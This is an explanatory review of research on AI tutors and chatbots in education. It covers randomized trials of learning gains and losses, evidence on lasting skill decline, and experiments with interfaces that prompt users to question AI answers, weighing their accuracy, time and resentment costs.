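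In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) studied an optional AI tutor. They randomly assigned students in 18 Tennessee middle schools to use Khan Academy, a website with lessons and exercises, during daily remedial mathematics sessions. The site included Khanmigo, an AI tutor set up to coach students instead of giving them answers. Over a school year, scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations, about as much as Khan Academy achieves without an AI tutor. Students rarely used Khanmigo and seldom discussed mathematics with it when they did. Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat that the technology is ready for a "keen, engaged student", but that most students do not use it that way.

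University studies have found both gains and losses. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) reports a gain of 0.32 standard deviations in classes where instructors had designed their own AI tools. Most of the tests were supervised pen-and-paper exams. *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring* (October 2026), which covers 30 instructors at one American university, compares sections of the same course and reports that access to an AI tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations. Course grades often include homework and participation, so they may not measure only what students could do alone.

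| Setting | How the AI entered the course | Effect (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Sierra Leone, schools | Teachers built lessons around it | +0.26 |
| Tennessee, schools | Students could consult it while practising | +0.06 to +0.08 |
| 19 universities | Instructors designed their own tools | +0.32 |
| One American university | Some sections had access to a tutor | −0.37 |

The two clear gains came from courses in which teachers had planned how students would use the AI. In Tennessee, students had an AI tutor designed to make them think, but they mostly didn't use it. *Access is Not Enough* (2026) reports the same problem in two trials of an AI reading platform for younger children. Nearly half of the children who worked without a human helper never used it, despite having time set aside, and the rest averaged 2 to 5 minutes a week. Having a helper who encouraged the children added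 only 1 to 4 minutes.

Planning by teachers may explain the difference, but the trials also varied in age group, subject, tool and length, and none randomly assigned teacher planning on its own. Students in Sierra Leone may also have had more to gain, because qualified teachers are scarce there.

*Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to isolating what a tutor adds, because it varied features of the same mathematics exercises. After a mistake, students with AI help were more likely to get the next attempt right. Requiring three correct answers in a row did not by itself improve scores on a later test. Combining AI help with that requirement produced the best delayed results, but the gains were only marginally significant and mostly on material students had practised.

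### How long the effects last

A lasting effect could mean that people never learned something, lost a skill, or became worse at thinking in general. Most warnings about AI are about general thinking, though most of the evidence is about particular skills or knowledge. Cash, Kelly and colleagues make a similar distinction in a review that Dolan summarises. They expect skills such as algebra or flying a plane to get worse when people stop practising. Basic abilities such as attention and working memory (holding information in mind for a few seconds) are probably much less at risk, because they change little with training.

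The longest delay before testing in these trials was 45 days, in Barcaui's comparison of 120 students who researched a topic either with unrestricted use of ChatGPT or by traditional study. On a surprise test after that delay, the ChatGPT users scored 11 percentage points lower, according to Fan. This is good evidence that they retained less of that topic, but it does not show that they would have been slower to learn the next one.

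To see whether AI changes a skill, researchers have to test people repeatedly on new material. Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025) did this in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, an MIT Media Lab study of 67 adults recruited online in Britain and the United States. Participants completed one session at the start and others two and four weeks later. In each session, they judged whether four news items, each with a headline and a picture, were real or fake. They then discussed each item with a GPT-4o chatbot that argued for the right answer, and judged it again. Finally, they judged new items without help.

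The chatbot raised accuracy by about 21 percentage points on the items people had discussed with it. On new items they judged right afterwards, people were 15.3 points less accurate in week 4 than in the first session. They became worse at spotting fake news but stayed about as good at recognising real news. Conner-Simons reports in *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news* that roughly a quarter of participants nonetheless felt they were improving.

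Both tests behind the 15-point fall came straight after a conversation with the chatbot, although Conner-Simons describes the fall as a decline from before the study started. Each session also began with items that people judged alone, before any conversation that day. Accuracy on those items was 6.8 points lower in week 4 than at the start of the study, which could easily be chance (the interval runs from a fall of 15.3 points to a rise of 1.7). Someone who had lost the skill should have done badly at the beginning of a session as well as at the end. Rani and colleagues suggest that people became dependent or tired during a session and partly recovered before the next one.

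The study had no group that judged the same news without a chatbot. People may have grown bored by the third session, or the later fakes may have been harder to spot. Still, the results show fairly clearly that being talked out of a series of false beliefs did not teach people to spot new fakes.

The kind of engagement may also matter. People whose chatbot had asked more guiding questions were better at spotting fakes at the start of sessions (a correlation of 0.46), and those whose chatbot had given the answer away immediately were worse (−0.31). But the chatbot adapted to each person, so it may have asked more questions of people who already reasoned well. The researchers also tested many features of the conversations, and some would correlate with accuracy by chance.

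Kosmyna and colleagues' essay study is better known but provides less evidence about how long the effect lasts. Only 18 of the 54 participants took part in the last session. Those who had used ChatGPT remained less engaged when they wrote without it, according to *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026). Kosmyna and colleagues call this "cognitive debt", by analogy with the debt software developers build up when they take shortcuts. Stanković and colleagues criticised the sample and the brain recordings, and think the results should be interpreted more conservatively.

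Even if the recordings are accurate, they do not show that anyone's ability to write had declined. People who had let ChatGPT write for them had less recent practice at composing essays, and they might have needed only one or two more to catch up with the others. The study ended too soon to test this.

Records from hospitals and teaching platforms cover longer periods but lack random assignment. After AI-assisted colonoscopy was introduced, doctors found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 22.4% of the examinations they did without AI, down from 28.4% before. Yao cites this drop among experienced professionals, not students, as a measured loss of skill. However, the comparison is between two periods, so changes in the patients or in how doctors worked could account for some of the fall.

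Rismanchian and colleagues analysed 3.2 million interactions with an adaptive tutoring system over ten years. *PAUSE* reports that after ChatGPT's release, students spent much less time on problems that AI can easily solve. Fan adds that their scores fell on supervised tests of what they remembered and rose on unsupervised ones. An influx of weaker students does not easily explain this, because scores should then have fallen on both. The results are consistent with students having AI do their practice for them, but the records do not show which students used AI.

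Other long-term results are more encouraging. In a study that Yao cites, call-centre workers who had been using an AI assistant still handled chats faster when it broke down than they had before they got it. In a three-month experiment with patent lawyers, senior lawyers who had used AI did better than the control group on a later task without it. Junior lawyers gained nothing on average, but more of them did either well or badly. The researchers think AI helped some juniors learn but took the place of learning for others, so the average could hide both benefit and harm.

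### What would show lasting harm

A convincing test would measure what people can do without AI, then randomly assign them to different ways of using it or to none, and test them unaided months later on familiar and unfamiliar problems. Fan proposes a similar research programme, which would also record what people actually do with each tool. He wants to see whether more delegation leads to more harm, and whether the result holds in several places. He thinks nobody can tell from the present evidence whether AI is helping or harming the population's skills overall.

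Researchers cannot force people to think, but they can randomly choose whom to encourage. Suppose they teach a random half of a year group to question chatbot answers, and the share who do so rises from 20% to 50%. If average scores on a later unaided test rise by 3 points, the effect on the people who changed their behaviour is

effect of questioning = difference in scores / difference in share who question = 3 / 0.30 = 10 points

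The calculation works only if the lessons affect scores through questioning alone. If the lessons also made students more interested in the subject, the 10-point estimate would be too high.

Such a trial would have to be large. For an 80% chance of detecting an effect of d standard deviations, each group needs roughly 16/d² people, or 400 for an effect of 0.2 and 1,600 for an effect of 0.1. Fan expects effects of about this size in ordinary use. Classes complicate the calculation further because students in the same class tend to have similar results. If Rani and colleagues had split their 67 participants into two groups, they could have reliably detected only a difference of about 0.7 standard deviations or more.

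Researchers would also need to find out whether a loss is permanent. They could have everyone work without AI for a few weeks after the main test and then test them again. If the former AI users caught up quickly, they had only been out of practice. If they learned new material more slowly than people who had never used the AI, that would be much better evidence of damage to their ability to think.

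## Whether interfaces that prompt thinking help, and what they cost

Teachers can advise people to question AI answers, but designers can build software that makes them do so before they can use an answer. Supporters cite experiments like the one by Buçinca and colleagues, in which cognitive forcing reduced overreliance. Critics expect people to ignore or resent the prompts, and suspect that those who respond will reject more right answers as well as wrong ones.

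A full test of an interface that prompts thinking would measure how many wrong AI answers people accept, how many right ones they reject, how long they take, how much they like the interface, and what they can do afterwards without AI. None of the main tests of recent designs covers all of this, so a design that does well in one experiment may have drawbacks that nobody measured.

### Questioning a plan and completing an explanation

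Many AI tools now show a plan before carrying out a request. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested whether questions about the plan help people notice mistakes. They had 214 people review plans and drafts that GPT-4o had prepared for five writing tasks, such as analysing reviews of a productivity app. Three of the five plans contained a planted error: a wrong step, a missing step or irrelevant steps. Participants rated how ready the work was, answered a prompt, rated the work again and wrote feedback. The researchers counted accepting work that contained an error as overreliance.

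One group had to pick a step and decide what the AI had assumed in proposing it. A second group picked the most important step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group answered both prompts, and a fourth just clicked "Proceed".

Suppose the plan for the app reviews begins by discarding every review shorter than ten words. The assumption is that short reviews contain nothing useful, which a reader can check by reading a few. A reader who is asked what would happen if the step failed can answer that the summary would be longer, without considering whether the step was a good idea.

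People who looked for assumptions missed the fewest errors and people with the "what if" prompt missed the most, a statistically reliable difference. But the assumptions group did not differ reliably from the group with no prompt, so the conclusion that the assumptions prompt "most effectively reduced overreliance" is stronger than the evidence supports. The assumptions group also rejected error-free work least often, but those differences could be due to chance. Participants rated their workload about the same in all four groups.

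Ghosh and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that adjusts for differences between people and tasks, and its published results point the other way.

| Prompt | Rank for accuracy before adjustment | Published adjusted accuracy | 100% minus that figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumptions | 1st | 33% | 67% |
| Both prompts | 2nd | 42% | 58% |
| None | 3rd | 52% | 48% |
| "What if" | 4th | 58% | 42% |

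The figures in the last column are in exactly the same order as the unadjusted figures. The model also gives higher accuracy for the tasks with planted errors, although participants did worse on them. The most likely explanation is that the model was predicting mistakes and the researchers labelled the result as accuracy. If so, the model predicts higher accuracy with the assumptions prompt than with no prompt, although the difference is significant in only one of the two tests they report.

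The researchers write that users found the "what if" prompt more helpful than the assumptions prompt, but the difference in the survey was not reliable. People rated the two prompts together as most helpful, although the combination did not reliably reduce overreliance. In separate interviews with 12 people who had tried each prompt and a version with no prompt, six preferred the assumptions prompt and four the "what if" prompt. The researchers did not report how long the prompts took or test anyone without AI.

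A designer can also leave out part of an explanation, so that the user has to work out the rest. In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025), Sander de Jong and colleagues tried this with 264 people looking for the shortest path through a network and 210 correcting spelling and grammar. Each AI suggestion came with no explanation, a partial one or a full one. Partial explanations reduced overreliance compared with none, but full explanations reduced it more.

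The result fits the effort view better, because a complete explanation leaves less work for someone who wants to check the answer. If the extra thinking had been the main protection, the partial explanations should have done best. Withholding information could still help people learn, as it did in the nutrition experiments by Gajos and Mamykina. The outcomes listed for *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* are overreliance and how it varied with task difficulty and need for cognition. They do not include how often people rejected correct answers, time taken, satisfaction or performance on a test without AI help.

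### Reminders and restrictions during a chat

Some designs leave the AI's answer unchanged and remind people to think about their own thinking. *MetaCues* (Singh, Taneja and colleagues, 2026) tested such reminders, known as metacognitive cues, in a search chatbot running on GPT-4o. The 146 participants had up to 25 minutes to research either whether to ban social media for under-16s or whether to let students listen to music during exams. Some participants received a new cue about every two and a half minutes. It might suggest opening a source, asking a follow-up question, noting down a thought of their own or looking for a missing perspective. If someone was already doing what a cue recommended, the software usually praised them instead.

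The researchers measured how widely people searched by turning each query into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and then comparing it with the person's average query:

breadth = average of (1 − similarity between a query and the person's average query)

With cues, breadth rose from 0.28 to 0.34 for the music question. For the social media question, the rise from 0.23 to 0.26 could be chance. Breadth tends to rise with the number of queries, since someone who asks only one question scores zero. People with cues asked more questions about music (9.3 on average, compared with 6.0), which could account for part of the extra breadth, though this difference could also be chance. The cues did not reliably increase the number of sources people opened or the time they spent.

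People who received cues were more confident in their opinions afterwards. Singh and colleagues suggest that reflecting more may have made people feel better informed, but acknowledge that the confidence may not be justified. Some people may also have felt confident because of the software's repeated messages that they were doing well. The researchers did not measure whether people accepted false claims, rejected true ones or liked the cues. They tested learning at the end but have not yet analysed the results.

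Other designs make the chatbot itself harder to use. Chen and Gero (2026), in *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, had 24 people write short paragraphs on topics such as nuclear power. Each person wrote one paragraph with an ordinary chatbot, one without AI, and one with each of six restricted chatbots, all running on GPT-4o:

- Two required a contribution, either a request of at least 20 words or the user's own tentative answer before the reply.
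- Two restricted access, by showing the reply only while the user held down four keys, or for 15 seconds at a time.
- Two changed the reply, by limiting it to one sentence or by answering only with questions.

All six versions made the task slower and more demanding than the ordinary chatbot did, and all six made people feel more strongly that the text was their own. People took 3.2 minutes on average with the ordinary chatbot. The version that required long requests added 3.4 minutes, and the version that only asked questions added 3.0. When people later tried to recall what they had written, they scored 38% with the ordinary chatbot and about 78% with the version that only asked questions. People who received only questions had to write every sentence themselves, so their better memory of their own text does not show that they understood the topic better.

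Asking users for their own answer first did not reliably improve recall. Chen and Gero suggest people contributed an idea but could then adopt the finished prose the chatbot built on it. The answer-first design in the nutrition experiments had a similar weakness.

When writing a paragraph of 50 to 80 words that needed no research, people took longer on average with each of the six restricted chatbots than without AI. Writing without AI also produced the best recall (88%) and the strongest sense of ownership. The researchers did not compare the quality of the paragraphs, or measure whether people accepted wrong answers or rejected right ones.

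### Working through AI-written code

Only one of these tests, a study of programming, included similar tasks done later without AI. In *Exploring the Design Space of Cognitive Engagement Techniques with AI-Generated Code*, Kazemitabaar, Huang and colleagues (2024) recruited 82 students from a university course and divided them among eight versions of a coding assistant. One version only showed the code with an explanation. The others made students do something with it, such as retyping it, finding planted errors, putting scrambled lines in order or predicting the values of variables. In one of these, called Lead-and-Reveal, students had to explain what the next step should do before they saw the code for it. After four tasks with their version, all the students wrote two similar programs without AI.

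| Version | Average time with AI | Score without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Code and explanation shown immediately | 10 min | 31.5 |
| Each step explained before its code appears | 15 min | 58.3 |
| Scrambled lines to put in order | 18 min | 54.1 |

The students who explained each step scored nearly twice as high as those who were given the code. But with about ten students in each group, the true effect could be anything from zero to more than 50 points. The p-value was 0.058, far above the threshold of 0.007 the researchers had set to account for making seven comparisons. They estimate they would have needed 153 students for a 90% chance of detecting differences of the size they saw.

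Not all the effort these versions required was useful. Retyping the code took 17 minutes, about as long as the puzzle, but Kazemitabaar and colleagues associate it with lower scores, and one student called it "extremely annoying". Students who had to find planted errors reported the most frustration (73, compared with 47 for those given the code), and several said the errors confused them. Retyping did not help in Shen and Tamkin's trial either.

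In a second study with 42 students, those who used an improved version of Lead-and-Reveal judged more accurately how well they could write similar code than when they were simply given the code, and they did not find it more demanding. Accurate self-assessment is useful because students who overestimate themselves have little reason to practise. But the researchers did not measure how often students accepted wrong code or rejected correct code. The first study also had no group that practised without AI, so it cannot show whether the best version improves on ordinary practice.

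### Do prompts help only those who already like to think?

In the meal experiment, forcing people to think mostly helped those who already like to, at least when the AI gave the full decision. Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* describes a similar result from a Beijing Normal University experiment with 1,000 students who used ChatGPT. Their general willingness to think influenced how they treated its answers more than their wish to check whether particular claims were accurate. People with a high need for cognition also gained more in the experiments with partial explanations.

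Ability may matter as well as inclination. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (de Jong, 2026) reports that participants in those experiments engaged with the partial explanations when they felt able to reason for themselves and otherwise relied on the AI. Interfaces that prompt thinking could therefore be least likely to protect the people who most need it.

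Not every experiment shows unequal gains. Ghosh and colleagues checked whether their prompts worked differently for people with different thinking styles, but accounting for thinking style did not reliably improve their model of accuracy. With 45 to 60 people per group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference. Unequal benefits also appeared in the nutrition experiments when people saw only an explanation, so they are not unique to prompts.

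A prompt that helps some people more than others is harder to justify if those who gain nothing still have to put up with it. One solution is to adapt prompts to the user, for instance by withholding answers from trainees but not from experts, who may find the delay tedious. De Jong objects that the software would then have to assess people's competence, which takes away some of their control over their own development.

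### Do people learn to click through?

Some people get around these prompts within minutes. Chen and Gero's software required requests of at least 20 words and rejected any that repeated the same sentence too often, so one participant reached the minimum by adding strings of single letters. Another pasted in text from the chatbot's earlier replies. A researcher who only counted words would have recorded both as more engaged.

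De Jong expects even cooperative users to respond to the prompts more and more automatically, as people do with security warnings they have dismissed many times. Reliance may also grow while the prompts lose their effect. *Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI* (2025) describes an experiment in which overreliance on an AI that recommended answers increased with repeated use. This happened even when the sessions were short and spread out, so tiredness is an unlikely explanation.

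There is also some contrary evidence. People in the assumptions group had to answer a question about only one step of the plan, but on average they answered questions about several. They were paid, though, and knew that good feedback could earn them a bonus. As de Jong notes, most tests of such designs last a single session, so they cannot show whether people still read the prompts after a few months.

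One way to slow the decline is to prompt less often. Suppose an AI is right 98% of the time, so 20 of every 1,000 answers are wrong. A prompt on every answer would interrupt people unnecessarily 980 times. If the software could instead flag only 100 answers, including 12 of the 20 wrong ones, about one flagged answer in eight would be wrong, and people would have a much better reason to take the prompt seriously. But the other eight wrong answers would have no prompt, and people might assume they were correct for that reason.

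De Jong also worries that people could come to rely on prompts that keep working. A doctor who reconsiders a diagnosis only when the software prompts her may never form the habit herself. If the hospital switched to software without the prompt, she might stop reconsidering.

### Do prompts improve judgment or only reduce acceptance?

On the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, Jessica Hullman says she is disappointed by research that finds interrupting people improves their decisions. She is wary of claims that a small nudge has a big effect. If a pause is enough to fix a problem, people were probably not paying attention, and the harder cases are people who reason carefully from mistaken beliefs. She suggests using a simple interruption as a baseline to measure how much a more elaborate design adds. Ghosh and colleagues, for example, had no group that only waited before giving a final rating,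 so their experiment cannot separate the effect of thinking about assumptions from the effect of a delay.

A pause could also reduce overreliance without improving anyone's judgment. Suppose someone accepts 90% of an AI's right answers and 60% of its wrong ones, and a prompt makes her more hesitant, so she accepts only 75% of the right answers and 45% of the wrong ones. Her overreliance has fallen by a quarter, but the gap between the two rates is still 30 points, so she is no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. If the AI gets 80 of 100 questions right, she now rejects 3 more wrong answers and 12 more right ones.

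Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, provide the best evidence that this happens. They had 400 people answer two difficult logic questions from a law school admission test and estimate the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. Everyone answered first, then saw advice from GPT-4o, which was sometimes good and sometimes bad, and answered again. One group saw the plain advice. The others saw it with a reminder to verify it, with uncertain words highlighted, or in a form that only implied the answer. The researchers looked at cases where the person and the AI had disagreed, and calculated

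appropriate reliance ratio = share of good advice followed / share of bad advice followed

This measure can make prompts look more helpful than they are. In the example of the hesitant user, the ratio rises from 1.5 (90/60) to 1.67 (75/45), although the difference between the two shares stays the same. Even so, only the reminder reliably raised the ratio, and only on the logic questions. On those questions, the highlighting and the implied answers made people reject more bad advice. People also seemed to reject more good advice, though that increase could be chance. None of the designs reliably improved the ratio for the jars. People also took significantly longer with the implied answers.

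People's final answers to the logic questions were no more accurate with any of the three designs than with plain advice. Overall, 46% of final answers were right, compared with the 62% that would have been right if people had followed the AI whenever it was right and kept their own answer whenever that was right. In some conditions, people's confidence rose more after they wrongly followed or rejected the advice than after they rightly did so.

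Some prompts may do more than make people reject more answers. In Bo and colleagues' experiment, even the group with plain advice had to answer first, which is itself a form of cognitive forcing, so the other designs had less room to help. Forcing did raise discrimination in the meal experiment. People missed the fewest errors and raised the fewest false alarms with the assumptions prompt, though chance could explain much of that. This prompt directs people to something they can check, whereas a delay or a highlighted word gives them a reason to hesitate but little help in deciding whether the answer is right.

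### When a prompt is worth its cost

Suppose people use an AI for 1,000 answers, 20 of which are wrong. A prompt to think about each answer leads them to correct 5 more of the wrong answers but also to replace 3 more of the right ones with mistakes, so they end up with 2 fewer mistakes. At 20 seconds per answer, the prompts take about five and a half hours. If a mistake costs $10, as it might with a poor restaurant recommendation, the prompts save $20, which few people would consider worth the time. If a mistake costs $5,000, they save $10,000, which is well worth it.

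Even when the stakes are high, prompts help less if users have nothing to compare the answer with. In the study of AI plans, people had the source material in front of them, and those interviewed often went back to it when they answered the prompts. One interviewee had skimmed a draft without knowing how to check it, but when a prompt asked about assumptions, they noticed that the AI had assumed access to information the source did not contain. A patient who is asked what a chatbot assumed about her medicine may realise that she never told it her weight, but she cannot work out the right dose from that. A link to the official dosage table, or a pharmacist, would help her more than another question.

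When the aim is learning, the extra time may be well spent even if the AI is always right. It should still be compared with the same time spent practising without AI, which is why the good results for writing without AI matter. Different stages of a task may also call for different designs. One of Chen and Gero's participants wanted a chatbot that would ask questions during the search for ideas but give examples on request. Since July 2025, ChatGPT has had an optional Study Mode that works through problems step by step. Making it optional avoids much of the resentment but also lets people switch it off when they would learn most from it, much as the students in Tennessee seldom used their AI tutor.

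A teacher can avoid this problem by requiring the slower mode for an assignment. Employers have less reason to require it, because they often judge staff by how much they produce and, as de Jong points out, a competitor may offer the same AI without the delay. They would have to treat the lost time as part of training, which is easier to justify for a trainee who still has to learn the work than for an expert who can already judge the answer.
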